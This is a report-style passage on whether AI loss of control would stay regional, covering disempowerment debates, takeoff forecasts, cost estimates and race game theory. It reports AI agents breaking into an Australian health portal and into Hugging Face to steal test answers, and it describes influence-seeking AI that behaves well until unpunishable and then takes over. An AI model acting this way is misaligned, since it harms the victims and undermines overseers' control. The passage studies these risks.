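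In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that any of this would disempower everyone. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. He expects a few owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power. He thinks all humans could lose power even if developers had solved the technical problem of aligning AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

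Davidson also finds the thesis too abstract, and asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. He argues that only a few dozen people would have to agree to slow down, and that cooperation is easier because they deal with each other repeatedly. People could also study a slow problem as it developed, and use AI to help solve it.

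Kulveit responds that ownership depends on power. Ownership of a share or a house is often only a database record, and the owner keeps the property because a state enforces that record. This matters more once wages are gone. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will probably recover, while someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment may have nothing to fall back on. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* adds that experts on one part of society tend to assume that the other parts will stay sound. An economist may rely on the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist relies on people having enough money to organise, but both assumptions could fail at once.

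Defenders of the thesis sometimes point to the British monarchy to show that rulers can keep formal power after losing real control. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends the money. Critics reply that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

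Attempts to supply the missing causal model are still rough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. It gives little attention to taxes and welfare payments, which the critics rely on. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes another chain, proposed in a 2026 paper by Sahoo, in which people delegate more to AI because it is faster, their own skills decay, and they become less able to resist. The second chain seems more convincing because it could also affect people with plenty of money. Neither specifies how much a state has to need its people before it will serve them, so the thesis describes a plausible danger but cannot yet support a forecast.

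Davidson himself worked out a stronger version of the thesis, which he compares to the slower part of the researcher Paul Christiano's two-part account of how AI could go wrong. In Davidson's version, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries develop AI, so agreement is harder to reach than it would be between two governments. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. Those who insist on the truth deploy less AI and fall behind. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI that seeks power.

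The distribution of harm depends heavily on who the owners are. Davidson may be right that some humans would stay in control, but most of them would probably live in the United States and China. A garment worker in Dhaka is unlikely to own shares in an American AI company and cannot vote for an American tax on it. Ownership and law protect only people who own a share or have a say in the law. Labour exporters have little of either, and rich importers could lose part of what they have.

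*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only processes that reinforce the danger. People might also fight back, as English textile workers did by smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did by striking in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. The essay also expects events to unfold differently under different political systems. The European Union's job protections and welfare states may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures.

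Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolt much harder. If so, resistance has the best chance in countries that still need human police and soldiers, mostly the poorer ones. A successful revolt there could keep people in charge of their own government, but it would not give them control over AI systems in American or Chinese data centres.

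## Could loss of control stay within one country or region?

A government that cannot control AI systems in other countries has to hope that their effects stay there. A loss of control would remain regional only if both the AI system and the harm it causes stayed within the region, and one can spread without the other. An AI system on servers in California could shut down a port in Kenya. A failure confined to the Kenyan port could still raise food prices in Uganda, which imports through it. Researchers have not measured how well borders would contain either the systems or the harm, so the reasons in the next two parts are mostly inferences.

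### What could keep harm inside a border

Some AI systems may be too limited to spread beyond the country that runs them. If a system needs specialised machines, cannot copy itself and knows little about foreign computer networks, most of the damage will fall on that country. These limits weaken as AI improves, and they do not stop people from taking the same model abroad.

Physical infrastructure offers better protection, because an AI that mismanages a power grid can black out only the places the grid serves. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI, automatic safety systems disconnected their grid from France's, and most of Europe kept power. Iceland's grid is not connected to any other country's.

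A local war could confine an AI system if the system controls short-range weapons and the fighting has cut communications. Stix and colleagues describe an AI that escalates a conflict until both sides bomb each other. They expect people could usually contain the consequences in the end, or at least keep them within one part of the world, but they offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

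People might also shut the system down before it spreads to other countries. This is easiest when one company runs the only copy on its own servers and its engineers notice the problem within hours. A government could go further and cut its country's international network links, but that would also disconnect its banks and airlines, and it would be too late if the AI had already copied itself abroad.

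### What could carry it out

Loss of control would spread beyond one country fastest through computer networks. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it soon crippled companies elsewhere, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. An AI system that could plan and adapt, which NotPetya could not, would be harder to confine.

Copies of one model can cause the same failure in many countries, even if nothing spreads between those countries. If 40 finance ministries use a model that gives disastrous advice only during a currency crisis, one global crisis could trigger the flaw in all 40 in the same week. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that most AI risk, unlike nuclear weapons, is not confined to a few states and known places. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many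 models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the traffic in the Global South. This shift suggests how quickly countries can come to depend on the same models, though one marketplace cannot represent all AI use.

Anyone can download many of these Chinese models and run a private copy that the developer cannot switch off. A company that serves a model only from its own data centres could switch it off, but all its customers would then lose the service at once.

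Which countries a failure reaches can depend more on shared suppliers than on distance. In July 2024 a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, but China was mostly unaffected because few Chinese organisations used CrowdStrike. An AI failure at a large American supplier might similarly do more damage in Australia than in Cuba, though Cuba is much closer to the United States.

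Losing control of AI in one country could harm its neighbours by creating refugees. If power and water failed across a country for months, millions of people might flee to neighbouring countries, as they fled Syria during its civil war. Those countries would bear some of the harm even though they still had full control of their own AI. Markets would spread losses faster and further, especially from a place whose exports are hard to replace, as Taiwan's advanced chips are. If the AI system were in a large economy, its economic effects would almost certainly reach other countries, even if the system itself never did.

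### What the cost estimates say about geography

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of each of their eight bounded scenarios, in which people could eventually contain the damage. The table lists the scenarios from most to least expensive.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | How Stix and colleagues reached it | Where they count harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 25% to 35% of all people die, at $50,000 per death | Worldwide |
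| Automated companies cause lasting damage before people shut them down | $16.7 trillion | World output falls by 15%, as it did from 1929 to 1932 | Worldwide |
| An AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Average of two estimates of the cost of COVID-19 | Worldwide |
| A security AI locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to a whole country | United States |
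| A military AI provokes a conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | Average of two estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan | World economy |
| AI systems that run power grids impose long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5% to 15% of electricity demand goes unmet for three months | United States and European Union |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | One more adult in every hundred has an anxiety disorder, at $2,305 each in medical costs | United States |
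| An AI steals money and uses it for bribes | $3 billion | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" | No particular country |

Stix and colleagues based the death toll in their $120 trillion pandemic on the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of people in Europe. They chose slightly lower death rates for the world, which gives 2 to 2.8 billion deaths in a population of 8 billion. They multiplied these by $50,000, a value per life taken from the legal scholar Richard Posner, to get $100 trillion to $140 trillion, and used the midpoint. That is more than a year of world output, but it depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. At $500,000 each, the same deaths would cost $1,200 trillion.

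The $5.5 trillion conflict begins when an American military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. China responds, and skirmishes become common as other countries in the region deploy their own autonomous defences with little supervision. The $5.5 trillion figure is the average of two estimates of the loss, 1% of world output (about $1 trillion) and 10% (about $10 trillion), which are so far apart that their average is a weak guide. Both estimates count only disrupted trade, so the figure excludes the direct costs of fighting, the damage that would be most likely to stay in the region.

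None of the eight estimates is broken down by country. Two cover only the United States, but this is not evidence that the harm would stay there. Stix and colleagues assumed an American location when a scenario left it unclear, to compare costs consistently. In the blackout scenario, AI destabilises energy systems around the world and China threatens to intervene, but the estimate counts only unmet demand in the United States and the European Union.

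Their inputs do allow a rough split in two cases. The United States has about 59% of the electricity sales in the blackout calculation, so its share would be about $1.3 trillion and the EU's about $0.9 trillion, assuming the same percentage cut and price per unit in both places. If the pandemic killed the same proportion of people everywhere, India's share would be about $22 trillion and that of the United States about $5 trillion. In practice, countries with their own vaccine factories would probably lose a smaller proportion of their people, because the scenario expects clinical trials and industrial production to delay a vaccine.

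The hurricane comparison shows why it matters whether other countries are spared. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's annual output. Applying that percentage to the whole United States gives the upper estimate of $25.4 trillion, and a similar calculation from Hurricane Sandy gives the lower estimate of $1.28 trillion. After a hurricane, undamaged parts of the country can send engineers and supplies. In the scenario, the whole country is affected, so the United States turns to foreign aid, which other countries could send only if their own ports and hospitals still worked.

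### Wars between lesser powers

A regional loss of control might begin far from the leading AI laboratories. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946.

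In their account, a government that could lose a city next week is unlikely to wait for months of safety tests, so it may deploy a misaligned system that it would have rejected in peacetime, and then give that system more power. As the war drains officials and money, AI could take over work in intelligence, administration and even command, leaving fewer people to check its decisions. If something went wrong, outsiders would struggle to notice it, trace it to the AI and intervene, because there might be nobody with both clear legal authority and safe access to the machines. AI systems on different sides could also interact in unforeseen ways, even if each worked as intended.

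Kempkey and colleagues raise objections to every step. Commanders at war may become more cautious about new technology, since an unpredictable weapon can lose them a battle. If safe AI turns out to be as fast and capable as unsafe AI, even people in a hurry will have no reason to choose the unsafe kind. AI could help a weak ministry keep better records, and satellite images could make war zones easier to monitor. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether these wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates.

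Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and do not try to quantify it. The other two concern great-power war and terrorism. This hypothesis also depends on smaller states or armed groups getting AI capable enough to be dangerous. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make that easier, but Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when it will happen.

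Kempkey and colleagues do not address whether the harm would stay in the war zone. An AI system would struggle to expand in a place with broken power lines and no large data centres. But those conditions also keep inspectors out, and foreign backers may connect a local army to their own networks. Six outside states are involved in Sudan's war, for example. Elsewhere in the paper, they judge that more wars of this kind would probably make war between great powers more likely. If an AI failure in Sudan drew the United States and Russia into direct fighting, its effects would spread beyond the region.

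People also take what they learn in wars to other countries. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to the cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The rise began before those reports, so the figures are weak evidence that the war caused it. Kempkey and colleagues add that so far only human skill has spread this way, not knowledge of AI.

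### The incidents of 2026

Two small incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about whether loss of control would stay within national borders. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

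The second victim was Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. OpenAI was testing its AI's hacking ability with safeguards turned off, and the AI broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that two models were involved, one of them unreleased.

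| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | United States | United States |
| Victim's country | Australia | United States |
| Harm | The agent retrieved non-public data and parts of internal files; OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records | The models entered some of the company's systems to get test answers |
| Time to notification | 83 days until OpenAI emailed the agency responsible; 92 days until the prime minister's office knew | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later |

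The 92-day Medicare delay had several causes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government released to parliament. The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It did not email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next afternoon. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, before the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

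The agent harmed Australia, which had neither built it nor chosen to use it. The Australian government could repair the portal, but only OpenAI could stop the agent. However careful a state is with AI at home, it can therefore be harmed by a loss of control that happens entirely inside a foreign company. In this case, the company and the victim were in allied countries. A Chinese agency might have waited longer to hear from an American company, which is one argument for the incident channel that Washington proposed to Beijing in September. Even between allies, a warning that takes three months would come too late in a takeover that lasted three weeks.

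The Hugging Face case nominally stayed within one country, but the company has users in many others. If the models had tampered with popular software on the site instead of looking for test answers, people in dozens of countries could have downloaded the compromised software. OpenAI also had a chance to prevent the intrusion. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

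Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as calling the attack the "most visceral evidence" yet of how a loss of control might unfold. But it may be a poor guide to larger cases. On Stix and colleagues' scale, both incidents would probably count as deviation, the mildest degree, with damage far below $1.4 billion.

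The damage may have stayed local because there was so little of it. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ruled out "broader compromises" of the country's network. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access to the portal, so Australia did not have to remove an AI system that was trying to stay. A larger loss of control might involve a system with copies in twenty countries, and the Medicare case does not show whether those countries could remove it together.

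Both incidents also happened during OpenAI's internal training or testing, so they are weak evidence of how often AI products in ordinary use would break into foreign systems. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own internal models in July, according to the Center for American Progress. The total number of cases is unknown. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records two months later, and a more capable agent might have left no evidence in those records.

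## How long could harm stay uneven?

When one country loses control of AI, other governments can respond only if the harm takes long enough to reach them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate, and another 20 months to come into force after the first states signed it in 1968. If an AI that had taken over one country could reach the rest in three months, governments would not have time to agree on a similar treaty.

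### Recovery, stalemate or spread

The first country to lose control might recover. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), argued that people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sees some reason for hope because current models misread instructions or take forbidden shortcuts but do not usually pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. People can therefore use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude.

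Barak expects misalignment to grow or shrink as each generation of AI helps build the next, because it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. If each generation had 80% as much misalignment as the one before, about a tenth would remain after ten generations, while at 120% there would be about six times as much as at the start. Countries that use the same models would share the trend, so many of them might recover or get worse together.

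The harm could also stay uneven for a very long time. Shulman imagined AI systems with robot armies taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and robots. AI-controlled and human-controlled states would then coexist. He thought this could happen if power was closely balanced, but he expected most partial losses of control to end with humans regaining control or losing nearly all of it.

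A balance of this kind would be hard to maintain if AI-run economies grew faster. If they grew by 20% a year and Japan's by 5%, an AI-run economy that started at the size of Japan's would be almost four times as large as Japan's after ten years and 14 times as large after twenty. Japan could stay independent only if defending a country continued to take far fewer resources than attacking it.

Alternatively, the loss of control could spread to everyone. Wei Dai, another commenter, described a world in which some countries stop AI-managed companies from merging, for ideological or safety reasons. Others let a single AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage, and that AI eventually overpowers the rest of humanity, including the countries that blocked mergers.

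If the loss of control spreads, the uneven period ends when a cautious country hands over control itself or when a foreign AI overpowers it, whichever comes first. Suppose one country loses control in 2028 and its slower neighbour would do the same in 2035. If the first country's AI can overpower its neighbours after 18 months, the neighbour has 18 months rather than seven years, however careful it is at home.

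### How a slow decline could end suddenly

Christiano's essay described how a gradual loss of control could turn into a sudden one. He assumed that people would already be using AI widely, but if takeoff were fast enough, he expected the same problems to develop inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI becomes much better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. A police force can count complaints more easily than it can measure whether people are safe. An AI told to reduce complaints might begin by preventing crime and end by hiding police failures and intimidating people who complain. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct without AI, and the AI's corrections have the same problem.

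Most people get richer during this period, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano expects states that try to stop the process to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well at first because being useful is the best way to gain influence. People would need other AI systems to catch them, and those might seek influence too. There are occasional failures, such as an automated company running off with its customers' money. Societies that fix small failures well may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

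Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system then has less reason to keep behaving well, because nobody could punish it afterwards. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, their failures disturb others, and frightened people make things worse. He calls this a "correlated automation failure". The influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people can probably no longer remove them. The breakdown could also be quieter, with generals discovering that their orders are not carried out.

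Christiano says little about which states would suffer first, but his story suggests that a country could benefit briefly from its earlier caution. If it had kept human engineers in its power stations, its lights might stay on when its neighbours' went out. But it would also be poorer and have a weaker army, and it would soon have to deal with the AI systems that controlled those neighbours.

In his replies to comments, Christiano said the slow part could be short. He expected robots to take over perhaps on the order of a year after things went wrong, depending on how early the trouble began. At the time, he thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. By November 2026, he put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

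### Evidence about takeoff speed

AI can now choose experiments more efficiently than strong human researchers, at least on small problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. For comparison, the study used the best human attempt at each task from a group of 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

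The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would typically need ten. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

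The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in this way. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the recent change is mainly that AI reaches good answers sooner. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method because real research often lacks one. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

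When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because leading laboratories run many experiments at once on far more chips.

Evidence from inside a laboratory also points to faster progress. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

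*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Including other companies' models reduces the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

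Computing power may explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubles the labour but the number of chips stays the same, progress rises by 46%, and it doubles only if the company also doubles its chips. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would buy them more chips, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

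If so, limiting research computing could buy time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to improve AI, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company now uses 64%. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

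On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress. This suggests that a shortage of chips may slow AI less than many people assumed.

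It could also make a dangerous project easier to hide. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter inferred that an international pause could not last as long as its designers hoped. Another replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more computing than Kaplan's figure. If the first commenter is right, loss of control could begin in more countries, and other governments might not know where to look.

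How fast AI is improving depends on the measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. At OpenAI, pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster in 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in capabilities.

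Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual test for whether automated research would become explosive:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total research effort makes algorithms about 2.3 times as efficient. Once AI does the research, these better algorithms provide more research effort than it took to find them, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, doubling the effort makes algorithms only 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows down. In Davidson's illustration, the explosive cases take off within five to eight months of full automation, without new chips. Companies may overestimate *r* because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs, and past runs kept growing. Davidson thinks this error is probably small, but he asks companies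 to publish the data needed to check.

Forecasters who have seen much of this evidence still disagree. The table gives forecasts from November 2026 reported by Mowshowitz, by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
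| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | The same explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Earlier in the year, Patel would have said "at least the better part of a decade", but he changed his mind within three months. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% matters less than it seems, since either is high enough to justify a plan. But under Erdil's median of 2040, some countries could be far more automated than others for a long period, while Kokotajlo's forecast leaves little time for that.

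### Evidence about takeover speed

These measurements and forecasts concern how soon AI will become very capable. Even Christiano's estimate of when an AI could overthrow a government does not cover how long people would have to stop it once it tried.

The amount of work people have delegated to AI may matter as much as the AI's capability. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano said that once people had handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, those systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. A country could reach that point slowly and not notice until it tried to take the work back.

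The available estimates of takeover speed are mostly judgements. Christiano's figure of about a year comes from a comment he wrote in 2019. The three months in *AI 2027* come from a story, although each step in it was carefully thought out. The break-ins of 2026 show that a developer can take weeks to notice what its AI has done, but none of those systems tried to hold on to power.

Governments could collect better evidence without waiting for a disaster. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week and record which services staff could restore by hand, and how quickly. Repeating the test every year would show whether recovery was getting harder. The test would not show how an AI would resist, so the results would be a lower limit on how long recovery would take in a takeover.

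### Robots, factories and energy

Robots are still far from able to do all the physical work an AI would need people for. Erdil expects AI to be able to control robots well enough by next year to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Running a chip factory without people is much harder.

Building enough robots would take time even if AI could control them perfectly. Suppose an AI starts with 5 million suitable robots and needs 500 million. That hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, which would last more than six and a half years if robot factories could double the number every year, or about 20 months if they could double it every three months. Chip factories could add further delay. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI that built twice as fast would still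 need about two years.

Energy would limit an AI's growth more in some countries than in others. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out, and the gap is growing. An AI that controlled both countries might therefore expand its factories in China first. If it could control only one, it would have more room to grow in China.

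These bottlenecks delay the point at which AI can survive without people, but AI could take power well before then. In his exchange with Shulman, Christiano expected people to lose before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because an AI has easier options than winning an open war. The AI in *AI 2027*, for example, gains power by giving useful advice long before its factories can run without people.

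The delay could still affect how harm falls across states. An AI that needs Taiwan's chip factories also needs the people who run them, so it has a reason to keep Taiwan's power and food supplies working. It may have no reason to protect a country with few factories or minerals. Workers in the places the AI depends on could in theory refuse to cooperate, but they would have to organise across several countries while the AI offered rewards to anyone who kept working. Physical bottlenecks might therefore keep harm uneven for years without giving people a realistic way to recover.

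### Months or decades

The durations in this table are rough inferences. They count from the first serious loss of control in one country.

| What happens | How long harm stays uneven | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The country recovers | Weeks to about five years | People can still switch the systems off; the longest cases involve rebuilding staff and institutions |
| Some states stay under AI control and others do not | Decades, or permanently | Defence stays cheap enough to protect the states that people still control |
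| Loss spreads quickly to all states | Up to about three months | Governments have already given AI broad access, or the AI can overpower them without it |
| Loss spreads to all states after a physical build-up | One to seven years | The AI needs more robots, chips or energy before it can overpower the remaining states |
| Loss spreads to all states through slow adoption | Ten to twenty years | AI improves gradually, and no AI can overpower a state that has not yet handed over control |

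The evidence from 2026 makes the short durations more plausible than they were a year ago, because AI research has accelerated and several forecasters have moved their dates earlier. It does not rule out the long ones, since nobody has measured how quickly a very capable AI could turn its ability into control over a foreign state. If every state eventually loses control, a government that is not the first to do so might have three months to act, or twenty years.

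## How does the expected spread of harm change the case for cooperation?

A government has to decide whether to slow its own AI work while a rival may be speeding up, without knowing whether it has three months to act or twenty years. The decision depends partly on how badly a loss of control would hurt the country, and how soon. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how much severity and timing matter. Most of the models assume that a loss of control would hurt every state equally, which fits a fast, worldwide takeover but not a gradual or regional one.

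### Four outcomes of a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Their choices depend on four quantities. The capability gap is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win the race than to lose it if the AI stays under control, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the states are about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. C is how bad losing control of the AI would be relative to the value of safely winning the race, which the model sets at 1. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

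Roussel and colleagues assume that if the winner's AI escapes control, the winner and its rival both lose C. A state therefore gains no protection by letting the other build the dangerous system. This shared loss is the main difference between such an AI and an ordinary weapon, which its owner can aim at someone else.

A state's expected value is then

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − W) − (1 − *r*)C]

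where *s* is the chance that its own AI stays under control if it wins, and *r* is the same chance for its rival's AI. Pausing sets this chance at 100% and racing sets it at 85%. In return, racing makes a win more likely. When the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that median expert forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. But in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, and in an earlier survey the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. Both surveys were about advanced AI in general, so they do not measure how much danger a race adds compared with a pause, which is perfectly safe in the model.

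An outcome is stable if neither state would do better by changing only its own choice. The model has four patterns of stable outcomes. We calculated the examples in the table from the published formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Outcome | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and nothing else is stable | Equal states, C = 9 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Equal states, C = 3 |
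| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect it to end badly | Equal states, C = 1 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A clear leader, C = 3 |

In the Subversion example, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it considers worth the extra danger at this level of expected harm. The leader already expects to win, so racing would add risk for little benefit.

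For equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable once C passes 1.59. Once C passes 8.86, a state would pause even if it knew its rival was racing. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, with W at 0.7, these thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16.

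Other models give similar results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time to this game could create conditions for cooperation.

### The Manhattan Trap

Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15% whether the winner gains a little or everything. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk and the size of the gain are connected. If AI improves slowly, rivals can see a lead growing and have time to copy the technology or attack the project, so a decisive win probably requires a very rapid jump in ability. The same jump makes loss of control more likely, because methods that control today's systems may fail on much stronger ones, and developers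 would have little time to invent new methods. A race adds to this risk by drawing money and staff away from safety work.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and more harmful, in the same circumstances that would make winning the race so valuable, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. The race would also risk a war between great powers. Even a state that won without losing control of its AI would hand enormous power to the few people in charge of it, which in the United States could end democracy.

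Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

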